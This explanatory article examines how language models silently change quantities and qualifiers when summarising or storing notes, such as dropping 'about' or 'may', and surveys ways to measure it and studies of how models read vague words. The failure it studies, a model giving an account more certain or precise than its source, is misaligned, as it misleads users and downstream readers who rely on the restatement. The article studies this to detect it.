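# How language models silently change the quantities and qualifiers users give them

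## What counts as coarsening or sharpening

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, summarise reports, paraphrase emails, keep notes about a user for later conversations, and turn requests into commands for other software. Each of these outputs is a restatement, a text that should carry over the content of its input. A restatement can keep every name and topic and still change an amount, a likelihood or a duration. These changes are easy to miss because they often involve small words like "about" and "may".

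Suppose a user writes, "I'm working in Leeds at the moment, and about forty people may come to the reunion in a few weeks." A model stores the note, "The user works in Leeds. 40 people are coming to the reunion in three weeks." Nothing in the note looks wrong, but the rough head count has become exact, the possible guests have become definite, and "a few weeks" has become three. The note also drops "at the moment", so the job in Leeds no longer sounds temporary. A program that books the caterer from this note might order forty meals for a fixed date, whereas a person who had read the original message would probably have phoned the user first.

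### Comparing what each version allows

We can describe these changes precisely by comparing the situations each version allows. Let A be the set of situations that fit the original, and B the set that fit the restatement. A restatement sharpens when A contains a situation that B leaves out. For example, thirty-seven guests would fit the user's message but not a note that says exactly forty. A restatement coarsens when B contains a situation that A leaves out, as when "47 guests" becomes "dozens of guests", which allows sixty. The edit only sharpens if B lies entirely inside A, only coarsens if A lies entirely inside B, and does both if the sets overlap but neither contains the other.

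The same original can move in either direction:

| | Original | Sharpened | Coarsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | about forty people | exactly 40 people | dozens of people |
| Probability | they will probably come | they will come | they might come |
| Time | in a few weeks | in three weeks | at some point |

A purely coarser restatement of a true claim is still true, because every situation in A is also in B, but a sharper one may be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry points out that a claim becomes less likely to be true as it becomes more specific. A model that sharpens "about forty" therefore adds a risk of error that the user had avoided, without any new evidence about the guests.

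Most of these words are qualifiers, words or forms that limit a claim. A hedge marks the claim as uncertain. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists "may" and "could" as hedges, along with verbs such as "suggest" and "appear". Deleting the hedge from "the drug may cause headaches" sharpens the claim, because "the drug causes headaches" rules out the possibility that it never does. An approximator, such as "about", "nearly" or "roughly", loosens a number. Linguists often use the term more widely. *More or less an approximator* (Solt, 2019) describes a class of modifiers that can make a statement either more or less precise. A vague quantifier is an amount word without a fixed boundary, such as "few", "several" or "many".

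The sets have to reflect what a sensible reader would take the words to allow, which can differ from what they strictly entail. "All the files passed" entails "some of the files passed", so on logic alone, replacing "all" with "some" is a coarsening. But readers often take "some" to mean "some but not all", an enrichment that *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Montero, Moskvina and colleagues, 2025) describes as standard in the linguistic literature. Those readers will believe that at least one file failed, which the original ruled out.

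Verb forms raise a similar difficulty. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, discuss a user who writes "I am working at Corvida" and a stored note that reads "The user works at Corvida". The first form presents the job as ongoing and possibly temporary, while the second presents it as a standing state. Context can override either impression, since people also say "I am working" about jobs they keep for decades. The note is true when the model writes it, so Panthi and colleagues call the result a miscommunication in which nothing false is said. But the new wording removes a reason to check, some months later, whether the user still has the job.

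### Words with blurred edges

The definitions so far treat every situation as clearly inside or outside A and B, but many ordinary words are vague. A word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, situations where competent speakers cannot settle whether it applies. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1902 that for a vague proposition, there are possible states of things that the speaker's own habits of language, rather than anyone's ignorance, leave unsettled as "excluded or allowed". For example, the person who wrote "a few weeks" may have no answer to whether seven weeks would count.

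The definitions still work for phrases with blurred edges, because a single clear case is enough to decide most comparisons. Four weeks clearly counts as "a few weeks" but not as "three weeks", so the note in the illustration sharpened the original phrase. Swapping "a few weeks" for "several weeks" is harder to classify, because the two phrases share most of their clear cases and differ mainly at their blurred edges. There may be no fact about which phrase allows more.

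Replacing a vague word with a range, even a sensible one, is still a change, because it adds a boundary that the user did not draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "noonish", which does not mean "within ten minutes of noon" or any other interval with sharp ends. *VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025), a study of how people and models use quantifiers to describe images, notes that once a researcher defines "few" as less than 17% of the objects, the word has no borderline cases left and is no longer vague.

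Philosophers call a word general when it covers many different cases, which is separate from being vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "prime number" as an example of a term that is general but not vague. Many everyday words are both. For example, "child" covers boys and girls, and it also has borderline cases because no exact age marks the end of childhood. "Forty-something", said of a television channel, is general, and the range of channels it covers has fairly definite ends. A model can also sharpen a general word, for example by writing "channel 42", and in this case the user could have said which channel they meant if asked.

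*TRAVELER* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models reason about dates, separates explicit references such as "25th of December 2023" from references that depend on context, such as "yesterday", and from vague ones, such as "recently" or "some time ago". "Yesterday" refers to one definite day as long as the reader knows when the user wrote it. A stored note can therefore replace it with the calendar date without losing anything, and may mislead a reader the following week if it doesn't. Vague expressions such as "recently" and "just" can't be converted this way. Somebody who cooked risotto ten minutes ago has "just" cooked it and somebody who cooked it several days ago has not, but no fixed number of minutes separates the two.

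A restatement can also change the meaning of a vague word it copies exactly, by leaving out the context. Montero and colleagues set out the standard analysis, in which "many" means "more than some threshold" and the threshold depends on what people expect in the situation. Twenty people may be many at a seminar but very few at a football match. A summary that keeps "many people came" but omits the seminar loses part of what sets the threshold.

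### Round numbers

Whether changing "about forty" to "40" counts as sharpening depends on how people interpret "40" without a qualifier, and linguists disagree about this.

In 1999 the linguist Peter Lasersohn offered an influential account of loose speech, which Carter sets out in detail in *The Dynamics of Loose Talk*. Suppose Lena arrived at a party at 9.02 and a friend reports that she "arrived at 9 o'clock". If the question is who was there before midnight, nobody would object. Lasersohn proposes that "9 o'clock" literally means nine exactly but also has a "pragmatic halo", a set of nearby times that differ from nine only in ways people can ignore in that context. Here the halo might run from 8.55 to 9.05. "Exactly" shrinks the halo, while "roughly" and "about" move the looseness into the literal meaning, so that "Lena arrived at about 9 o'clock" is strictly true if she arrived at 9.02.

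On this account, the effect of deleting a word depends on the rest of the sentence. Deleting "exactly" from "Lena arrived at exactly 9 o'clock" coarsens the claim. Negation reverses the effect. "Lena didn't arrive at exactly 9 o'clock" is compatible with her arriving at 9.02, but without "exactly" it suggests that she came at some quite different time, so the deletion sharpens the claim. Counting deleted words would not distinguish the two cases.

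Round numbers in particular attract loose readings. Krifka generalises in *Be Brief and Vague!* that short, simple numbers suggest low precision and long, complex ones suggest high precision. The opening example is a road sign that gives the distance to Eagle Pass as 7 miles and 11.265 km. The conversion is arithmetically correct but absurd, because "7 miles" suggests a distance to the nearest mile and "11.265 km" suggests one to the nearest metre.

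A later paper, Krifka's *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, explains why round numbers are read approximately in terms of a listener's reasoning about the speaker. Suppose the speaker is reporting a whole number between 1 and 100, and the listener considers every value equally likely. If the speaker says "thirty-eight", the listener concludes that the speaker means exactly 38, because "forty" is shorter and would have served as well for an approximation. If the speaker says "forty", both readings are possible. But the exact reading covers one value, with a probability of 0.01, while the approximate reading covers a range around forty to which Krifka gives a probability of 0.08. The listener therefore does better to assume the approximate reading, unless the context calls for exactness, as an arithmetic lesson does. Length doesn't fully explain which numbers sound approximate. "Forty-five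 minutes" is longer than "forty minutes" but sounds rougher, because three quarters of an hour is a more natural unit of time.

If Krifka is right, dropping "about" before a round number changes the meaning little. The user studies in *Hedging and rounding in numerical expressions* (2013) support that view. Readers took bare round numbers as approximations, and adding a hedge did not change their interpretation. A hedge before a non-round number did shift readers from a precise reading towards an approximate one.

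Newer experiments suggest the opposite. Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, first confirmed that people know about rounding. Participants were more willing to call "30" a reasonable description of 27 or 33 marbles than to call "32" a reasonable description of 29 or 35. But that knowledge made little difference when they were asked what a speaker had meant. They accepted a range such as "27–33" as a restatement of "about 30" or "about 32" in 86% of trials, but as a restatement of the bare number in only 10%. When a second version of the experiment replaced the range with "close to 30", acceptance for the bare number rose to 37%, still far below the 87% for numbers with "about".

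The same experiments came close to testing the edit in the opening illustration. Participants read a sentence with "about 30" or "about 32" and judged whether, according to the speaker, there were 30 or 32, respectively. They agreed in 31% of trials in the first experiment and 68% in the second. The first included a practice round that tied ranges to explicit approximation, which may explain part of the gap. In both experiments, participants were substantially divided over whether the plain number misreported the speaker.

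The two sides may partly be describing different things. Katzir and Ariel tested counts of objects without indicating why the number mattered, and they note that measurements seem to invite looser readings than counts do. Many of Krifka's examples are distances and durations. Context also affects how precisely a number is read. Cummins (2019), in *Some contexts requiring precise number meanings*, accepts that "100 people attended" can count as true when 98 or 102 did, but argues that some contexts force the exact meaning. It seems safest to treat changing "about forty people" to "40 people" as a real sharpening for many readers, and changing "about forty kilometres" to "40 kilometres" as a milder one. A number field in a booking form is a simpler case, since the software treats 40 as exactly 40.

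### Same count, different message

Some edits barely change the amount but still change what a reader concludes. The standard example is "few" and "a few". *Complement set focus after positive quantifiers* (Poirier, Upadhyay and Klin, 2025) reviews earlier work in which people estimated that "few" denotes about 13% of a group and "a few" about 15%. But readers attend to different people after each phrase. After "a few of the fans went to the match", they tend to continue with the fans who went ("they enjoyed the game"), while after "few of the fans went", many continue with those who stayed away ("they watched it at home").

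Poirier and colleagues tested the same contrast by giving 75 students the last line of a story and asking them to write the three sentences before it. When the line began with "few", 54.8% of the stories explained why the number had fallen short of expectations. The share was 29.2% with "a few" and 3.6% with "many". A model that changes "few customers renewed" to "a few customers renewed" keeps roughly the same range of counts but removes much of the implication that renewals fell short of expectations, a change that comparing amounts alone would miss.

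Other edits coarsen in one respect and sharpen in another. Suppose a summary changes a report's "75% of patients improved" to "patients improve". The new sentence is a generic, a present-tense generalisation with no quantifier. Generics tolerate exceptions: one person with eleven toes makes "all people have ten toes" false, but not "people have ten toes". The summary therefore coarsens the share of patients who improved, which could now be 60% or 90%. It also sharpens the claim about who improves. The past tense limited the original to the patients the researchers observed and left open whether others would improve, while the generic suggests that patients in general do.

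### When a change matters

Many changes to a quantity are harmless. Converting 7 miles to 11 kilometres alters the distance slightly but keeps the level of precision, which is what a driver needs, and Krifka considers it a better translation than 11.265. A user who asks for a rough one-line summary has agreed to lose detail, and "dozens of guests" may be just what they wanted. But a request for brevity doesn't justify making a claim more confident by dropping a word as short as "may".

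Krifka's rule is that speakers should choose a level of precision adequate for their purpose. A speaker usually knows the purpose, but a model writing a note for later use often lacks that information, because the same head count might end up in a thank-you letter or a fire-safety form. A change in precision becomes a loss when the eventual reader would decide differently given the original wording and cannot tell that it was changed. Panthi and colleagues describe this problem in stored notes, where the later model receives only the note and cannot check with the writer what the user meant.

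An edit is silent when the model neither flags it nor asks the user about it. In the reunion note, the model could have written "about 40, not confirmed", which keeps the qualifiers and adds only two or three words. It could have asked the user whether forty was a firm number. It could also have sharpened openly by writing "assuming three weeks" beside the date, so the reader would know which part to check. "Silent" describes only the text, not whether the model represents the difference internally or intends to hide it.

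A silent change also differs from an ordinary factual error. If the user writes "47" and the note has "74", the note contradicts its source, whereas a sharpened note is usually compatible with the source and may be true. Belem and colleagues give the example of a radiology report that mentions chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for a finding, which a model's paraphrase presents as the explanation. Even if that turns out to be correct, the paraphrase misstates the report, and a doctor who relies on it may stop looking for other causes too early.

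For that reason Belem and colleagues distinguish the certainty a text expresses from factuality (whether the claim is true) and from calibration (whether a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct). When a well-calibrated model gives 70% confidence to each answer in a set, about 70% of those answers are right. Calibration concerns the model's confidence in its own answers, whereas the uncertainty in the reunion message is the user's, so a perfectly calibrated model could still write that forty people are coming.

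## How a change in precision or certainty is measured

Comparing the situations that two sentences allow works well for a single example, but a study of rewriting may involve thousands of pairs. Researchers therefore look for narrower signs of the same change, such as whether the rewrite sounds more certain than the source or keeps the source's digits.

### Certainty difference and distortion rate

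Belem and colleagues begin with a hypothetical function that scores the certainty of any text from 0 to 1. The certainty difference is the rewrite's score minus the source's score. If the source "the drug may cause headaches" scored 0.5 and the rewrite "the drug causes headaches" scored 0.9, the difference would be +0.4. A positive difference is inflation and a negative one is deflation.

The certainty distortion rate is the share of pairs whose difference is not zero. Suppose a model rewrites 100 sentences, making 30 more certain and 10 less certain and leaving the certainty of 60 unchanged. The distortion rate is 40%, made up of 30% inflation and 10% deflation, so inflation is three times as common as deflation. Reporting the two directions separately shows whether the model is biased toward one of them, since 20 rises and 20 falls would also give a rate of 40% but show no such bias. Averaging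 the differences could hide the distortion, because equal rises and falls cancel out.

### Why scoring one text at a time fails

The obvious way to measure a change in certainty is to score the source and the rewrite separately and subtract one score from the other. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers to score certainty, using people's ratings of scientific sentences. To test these classifiers, Belem and colleagues had two large models edit 400 scientific findings as lightly as possible, producing one version with the same certainty, one with less and one with more. Most edits changed only two to four words.

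The classifiers detected when a sentence became less certain but mostly missed when one became more certain, because many ordinary sentences already scored close to the maximum. On a scale from −2 to 2, one classifier gave a median difference of −1.03 for the weakened sentences and only 0.04 for the strengthened ones. Another gave 0.997 out of 1 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" that a liver process was important, and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it, although most readers would notice the change.

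Belem and colleagues asked gpt-5.4-nano, a small general-purpose OpenAI model, to rate texts one at a time from 0 to 1. It did no better, and often gave the same score to sentences that differed by a word like "strongly" or "potentially". They attribute this to the lack of a reference point.

### A judge that compares two texts

Belem and colleagues therefore gave both texts to a model judge, gpt-5.4-mini, and estimated the difference directly. The procedure has five steps:

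1. The judge receives the source and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", with no indication of which is which.
2. It explains what makes each text sound certain or uncertain, and then chooses from Clearly A, Slightly A, No Clear Difference, Slightly B and Clearly B.
3. A second call presents the same texts in the opposite order, because models can favour a text for its position.
4. The researchers convert both answers back to "source" and "rewrite" and combine them. Identical answers stand. If both answers pick the same text with different strength, the weaker one counts. If they pick different texts, the pair counts as a tie.
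5. The combined answer becomes a number from −2 (the source is clearly surer) to +2 (the rewrite is clearly surer).

Suppose the judge compares the two headache sentences, with the hedged one as the source. It answers "Clearly B" when the source is Text A and "Slightly A" when the order is reversed. Both answers pick the rewrite, so the pair scores +1 and counts as inflation.

An earlier version of the judge, which could only answer A, B or tie, gave the right direction for 99 of 100 deliberately weakened sentences and 91 of 100 deliberately strengthened ones. It was less accurate on 100 pairs that were supposed to be equally certain. It labeled 62 of them ties, reported a shift in 13, and gave inconsistent answers for the other 25 when the order of the sentences changed. It often described the difference as tiny in its explanation but still chose A or B, for instance between "may serve"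 and "could function as".

The final judge also sometimes gave conflicting answers when the order was reversed. This happened for 7% to 13% of scientific paraphrases, depending on the model that wrote them, and for 10% to 18% of newspaper-style rewrites. When Belem and colleagues gave these cases to a stronger model, GPT-5.1, it labeled half of them ties and found a shift in about 15%. It could not settle most of the rest. Counting conflicts as ties therefore probably hides a few real shifts, but too few to change the overall results.

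### How far people agree with the judge, and with each other

To test whether the judge rates certainty as people do, Belem and colleagues took 240 pairs of sentences, each a scientific finding and a model's rewrite of it. They recruited 138 people and kept 129 after quality checks. Each person compared the sentences in 20 pairs on the same five-point scale, giving about eleven ratings per pair.

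Participants agreed with each other only weakly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was about 0.25. Disagreement among readers in general may be greater, because the participants all had a university degree and could only enter the main study if they chose the majority answer on at least four of five screening examples.

The judge agreed with the group of annotators more closely than the average annotator did. Belem and colleagues compared each annotator's ratings with the average of everyone else's, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two sets of ratings put the pairs in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average annotator scored 0.34 and the judge 0.47. The strongest older classifier scored about 0.16 lower than the judge. This supports using the judge in place of one more annotator. But outperforming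 a single annotator is not a demanding test when annotators disagree this much, and at 0.47 the judge still differs from the group on many pairs.

### What this means for a headline rate

If a study reports that a model changed the certainty of 60% of sentences, then one judge saw a shift of any size between the original sentence and the model's version in 60% of pairs. Two readers of the same pair may well disagree about whether anything changed, so the figure doesn't establish that a reader would notice a change in 60% of the sentences.

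The measured rate also depends heavily on the threshold for counting a shift. For newspaper-style rewriting, Belem and colleagues found rates of 44% to 75% across five models when they counted any shift, but 4% to 16% when they counted only the "clearly" answers. The best of the older classifiers gave rates of 29% to 42% on the same rewrites.

A judge's mistakes can bias the rate as well. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, analyse the problem with two quantities borrowed from medical testing. Applied to certainty, sensitivity is the share of real shifts that the judge detects, and specificity is the share of unchanged pairs that it correctly leaves alone. The rate a study should expect to report is then:

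reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Taken at face value, the results on the deliberately edited sentences would give the judge a sensitivity of about 0.95 (the average of 99% and 91%) and a specificity of 0.87, since it reported a shift in 13 of 100 unchanged pairs. If a model distorted 20% of sentences, this judge would report about 29%, and if the true rate were 90%, it would report about 87%. An imperfect judge tends to overstate low rates and understate high ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the same formula applies when a judge chooses between two options.

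Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, a reported 29.4% becomes (0.294 + 0.87 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.87 − 1), or 20%. However, the correction requires a sample of pairs with known right answers, and Lee and colleagues assume that human raters either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. With an alpha of 0.25, a majority vote could supply labels, but they could hardly be treated as known right answers.

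Comparisons between models are safer than absolute rates. If the judge makes the same errors on two models' rewrites, those errors shrink the gap between the models but don't reverse it. Comparing inflation with deflation needs a little more care. Of the 13 false alarms in the controlled test, 9 were rises and 4 were falls. Thirteen is too few to establish a bias, but most were towards inflation, which is also the more common direction in Belem and colleagues' results.

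### Exact and approximate matching of numbers

Numbers look easier to check, because a program can search for the same digits. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) used this method to check 91,953 model rewrites of scientific abstracts. The program lists the distinct numerals in the original and calculates what share reappear in the rewrite. It extracts 3.5%, 1200 and 2020 from "CO2 levels rose by 3.5% across 1,200 sites in 2020", and ignores the 2 in CO2 because that digit follows a letter.

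Exact matching penalizes harmless changes in format and misses some changes in meaning. If the original has 0.37 and the rewrite has 37%, the program counts a loss although the quantity is the same. But a rewrite that changes "about 40" to "40" gets a perfect score, as does one that keeps two numbers but swaps the groups they describe.

Originals without numerals can also inflate an average score. Nakajima and Mizuno give a score of 1 to any rewrite of such an original, and nearly a third of their 4,000 abstracts contain no numerals. If rewrites of the other abstracts kept 70% of their numerals on average, the overall average would be about 80%.

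Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, propose a more forgiving check as part of their Composite Hallucination Index, a score for the faithfulness of summaries. A number in the summary can match the source in any of four ways:

- The values are identical after normalisation, so "2,500" matches "2.5K".
- The values differ by no more than 5%.
- The summary's value follows from the source by arithmetic, as when it adds two quarterly figures to get a half-year total.
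- The expressions refer to the same date, as "last Tuesday" and a calendar date can.

The 5% margin allows legitimate rounding. Katwe and colleagues give the example of "approximately 2.5 million" for 2,487,000, a difference of about 0.5%. This rounding still removes the exact figure, so by design the margin leaves some loss of precision uncounted. It can also miss added precision, as when "about 40" becomes "40", because the numerical value is the same.

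Similar edits can also fall on opposite sides of the margin. Rounding 48 to "about 50" changes the value by 4.2% and passes, but rounding 47 to "about 50" changes it by 6.4% and fails. A fixed percentage also doesn't account for the word "about", which marks the figure as rounded.

The evidence that this check tracks human judgement is weak. Katwe and colleagues compared the number component of their index with human ratings of 1,600 news summaries and found a correlation of 0.080. One reason is that 82% of the summaries had the top rating for consistency, which left little variation to predict. When they averaged the scores for each of 16 summarisation systems, the correlation rose to 0.39. The scores are also hard to interpret, because the published formula gives about 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when the source, a reference summary and the model's summary all contain the same numbers.

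### An illustration with ranges

Treating a phrase as a range separates a change in precision from a change in the amount. This illustration uses invented ranges. Suppose that "about 40 guests" means anything from 35 to 45. The range has a width of 10 and a midpoint of 40. For each restatement, we can calculate how much the width changes and how far the midpoint moves:

| Wording | Assumed range | Width | Change in width | Shift of midpoint |
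|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 40 (original) | 35 to 45 | 10 | | |
| exactly 40 | 40 to 40 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| nearly 40 | 36 to 39 | 3 | −7 | −2.5 |
| 40 to 50 | 40 to 50 | 10 | 0 | +5 |
| dozens | 24 to 96 | 72 | +62 | +20 |

"Exactly 40" only sharpens the original, because it narrows the range to its midpoint. "40 to 50" is as wide as the original range, so measuring width alone would show no change. But it rules out 35 to 39 guests and lets in 46 to 50, so it both sharpens and coarsens the original, as the shift in midpoint shows. An exact-match check would give full marks to the first three restatements, since all contain the numeral 40.

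The accuracy of these results depends on the assumed ranges. Changing "about 40" to "exactly 40" narrows the range by 10 if "about 40" means 35 to 45, but by only 4 if it means 38 to 42. These calculations are therefore more useful for comparing restatements than for measuring any one of them.

### Matched pairs

A high rate of change doesn't show what caused the changes. If a model drops "about" from many messages, it may be ignoring approximators in particular, or it may be deleting small words in general. A matched pair can distinguish these explanations.

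Suppose we write 100 pairs of messages. One message in each pair says "about 40 guests" and the other says "exactly 40 guests", and everything else is the same. A model writes a note from each message, and we record whether the note drops the word before the number. These results are invented:

| | Drops "exactly" | Keeps "exactly" |
|---|---|---|
| **Drops "about"** | 30 | 15 |
| **Keeps "about"** | 5 | 50 |

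The model drops "about" in 45 messages and "exactly" in 35. The McNemar test measures how easily chance could produce that gap. It uses only the 20 discordant pairs, in which the model dropped the word from one message and kept it in the other, and excludes the 80 pairs in which the model treated both messages alike. If the choice of word made no difference, the model would be equally likely to drop either word in a discordant pair, like a coin toss. Here it dropped "about" in 15 of them and "exactly" in 5. The chance of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses is about 0.021, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is about 0.041.

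The first figure comes from a one-sided test, which suits a study that predicted the direction in advance, and the second comes from a two-sided test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the two-sided exact test is too cautious. They recommend a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided figure. In the invented example, this lowers the figure from 0.041 to about 0.027. Across 9,595 scenarios designed to have no real effect, the mid-p version's false alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5%.

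A small p-value doesn't mean a large effect. With 10,000 pairs, the same split of 15 to 5 would give the same p-value, but the gap between the two words would be 0.1 percentage points instead of 10.

The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. In *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, each patient and family proxy answered several questions, and the paper warns that pooling related answers can understate the uncertainty. The same problem arises when a language model benchmark generates many pairs from one template. Panthi and colleagues used the one-sided exact test for LAPSE, their benchmark of invented user messages that differ only in verb form. Their 128 pairs per model came from eight templates, so they also ran a stricter test that counted each template as one observation.

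Researchers also have to decide what counts as a change. Panthi and colleagues used fixed rules based on particular words and verb forms. On a sample of 64 notes, the rules' labels matched one human annotator's on 60 and another's on 58. The original plan counted a note as losing the user's meaning if it kept "is working" but added "currently". The annotators didn't read those notes as a loss, so the researchers changed the rule.

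### What each tool misses

A model might rewrite the invented sentence "A trial of 47 patients suggests that the drug may nearly halve migraines" as "A trial of 47 patients shows that the drug halves migraines." The certainty judge should detect the loss of "suggests" and "may". Exact matching would give a perfect score because 47 is unchanged. Neither method is designed to detect the change from "nearly halve" to "halves". Katwe and colleagues acknowledge that their index cannot check quantities expressed without explicit numbers, such as "doubled".

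If the model instead changed only "47 patients" to "dozens of patients", exact matching would catch it, but the certainty judge should report a tie because every hedge is still there. Real rewrites also contain errors that one of these tools misses. When two people read 80 of the rewrites in Nakajima and Mizuno's study, they found one that had dropped the word "weakly" from a reported increase, which a count of surviving numerals cannot detect.

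The judge's human validation covers only single sentences from scientific papers, not chat messages or an assistant's notes about a user. Belem and colleagues also applied a version of the judge to whole abstracts and medical reports, where it must first find the matching claims, but they describe those results as initial evidence.

Comparing matched pairs can miss a change that affects both messages in a pair. If a model dropped "about" or "exactly" from the notes for all 200 messages in the invented experiment, there would be no discordant pairs, and the McNemar test would show no difference between the two words.

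## Tests of what models take vague words to mean

The earlier illustration assumed that "about 40 guests" means 35 to 45. Researchers test what a language model takes a vague word to mean by asking it for a number, a rating or a description of a picture, and comparing its answers with people's. These experiments use single words, short invented sentences and images, not documents or users' own messages.

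In a comparison of a model's answers with people's, the spread matters as much as the average. Suppose people's readings of "a few weeks" range evenly from two weeks to six, and a model always answers four. The averages agree, but a plan based on the model's answer allows too little time for someone who meant six.

### Amounts

For VAQUUM, Wong and colleagues chose 1,089 photographs, each showing 2 to 100 objects of one kind. They asked 203 people to rate sentences such as "There are many apples in the image" on a slider from completely inaccurate to completely accurate. As the number of objects increased, ratings for "many" and "a lot of" rose along nearly identical curves. Ratings for "few" and "a few" fell, and those for "some" fell less steeply.

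The researchers then used three methods to test five open vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They measured the probability each model assigned to each sentence as an answer to a question about the amount, asked the models to rate the sentences from 0 to 100, and presented all the sentences together as a multiple-choice question.

In the first test, the model LLaVA-OneVision came closest to people. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.54 for "a lot of" and 0.52 for "many", but only 0.22 for "some". For another model, InstructBLIP, every correlation was close to zero. The human-like trends disappeared when the researchers asked the models to describe the image rather than the amount specifically.

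In the ratings test, the models that gave usable answers mostly chose the ends of the scale, whereas people can place a borderline case in the middle of the slider. These models also accepted "some" for almost any number of objects, perhaps because they took it to mean only that the objects were there. A model that fully accepts or fully rejects "many" in effect treats the word as having a sharp boundary, although it may be bad at using rating scales. Wong and colleagues averaged the human ratings for each image, so VAQUUM doesn't show how disagreement among people compares with variation in the models.

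A strange answer about a photograph is also hard to interpret, since the model may have miscounted the apples or misused the word. Montero and colleagues separated these explanations by asking two questions about each image. Each image contained 100 shapes, a mix of black squares and white circles. Participants chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" to describe the squares, then estimated the proportion of squares in bands of ten percentage points. Comparing each participant's word with their own estimate removes most of the effect of miscounting.

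The study involved 240 people, 40 in each of six languages, and five models. Two, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, were "thinking" models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. The other three, including GPT-4o, were general-purpose.

The thinking models mostly put the four words in the same order as people did but used them for different proportions. People's use of "most" peaked at 91–100% of the shapes, while the thinking models' use peaked somewhere between 51% and 70%. The lack of "all" on the menu may have pushed people's use of "most" upwards, but the models had the same menu. GPT-4o used "most" even where it is false. The word requires more than 50%, but the middle half of GPT-4o's uses ranged from 40% to 70%.

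"Many" was among the hardest words for the models. The middle half of people's uses covered 40% to 80% of the shapes, while thinking models had a lower range half as wide, from 30% to 50%. The difference between people and thinking models was statistically significant in every language except Catalan. But models don't always use a word more narrowly than people do. In Spanish, the middle half of GPT-4o's uses of "many" ranged from 10% to 70%.

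This experiment is most relevant to coarsening because participants chose a word to fit a picture. A model that is given a figure of 42% and writes "many users complained" may be using "many" as it usually does, while its readers picture a larger share.

### Probabilities

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) combined 20 studies that asked people to put numbers on 52 verbal probability expressions (phrases such as "unlikely" or "almost certain"). The averages varied only modestly between groups such as students, physicians and science writers. The main exception was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people.

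Mosteller and Youtz also suggest that adding "very" roughly halves a word's distance from the nearer end of the scale, and that negating the word puts it about half that distance from the opposite end. If "likely" means 70%, then "very likely" means 85% and "unlikely" means 15%. "Likely" is therefore 20 points from 50%, while "unlikely" is 35 points from it. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found the same asymmetry in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, where positive expressions were closer to 50% than their negative counterparts, except for phrases with "chance".

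*Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) tested whether models could choose between a fitting and a badly wrong probability word for a described situation. People chose correctly about 90% of the time, while GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two small models of the period, scored between 46% and 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-4 matched people on "almost certain" and "highly likely" but differed significantly on 12 of 17 expressions. For "likely", its median answer was 15 points away from the human median.

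Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic made the broadest recent comparison in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). They tested 19 models, from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model to assign a probability from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions, presented one at a time without a surrounding sentence. They repeated every question ten times and compared the results with Mosteller and Youtz's averages.

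On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave somewhat higher numbers to most of the others. The shift is easiest to see by adding up the averages for opposite words:

| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models |
|---|---|---|
| very unlikely + very likely | 93 | 95.7 |
| unlikely + likely | 85 | 95.7 |
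| improbable + probable | 84 | 91.3 |

The human sums are close to what the halving rule predicts, while the models' answers for opposite words are closer to mirror images. The models' answers for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to about 11 points more than people's, or five to six points per word. Petridis and colleagues found weak evidence that the models' answers rise more for negative words than for positive ones, by about two points on average, but they treat this difference as only suggestive.

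"Possible" had the largest gap, with averages of about 51 for models and 37 for people. The human average is not a typical answer, because some people in the human studies put "possible" near zero and others put it near 50. The models' average is close to the second group's answers, so models may be interpreting the word as many people do but missing the near-zero interpretation.

#### How much the answers vary

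Several of the leading models gave nearly the same number every time for almost every expression. Tang and colleagues had seen an extreme version of this in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the test sentences were about "he" or "she", the models always gave the same number for some expressions, including "highly likely", while people's answers still varied.

Repeated answers from one model are different from answers by many people, so they don't by themselves show that models have lost the human range. Someone who always translates "likely" as 70% may still accept 60% or 80%. Reagan and colleagues asked people which range of numbers best fit each expression. Petridis and colleagues asked for a single number, so their results don't show what other values a model would accept.

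Some of the variation has little to do with meaning. When Petridis and colleagues asked for an explanation along with the number, most models' own answers became more consistent, but the models differed more from each other. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, sometimes reversed the scale and in one explanation estimated "impossible" at 90%. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it was estimating how often the text of the question would appear in ordinary writing.

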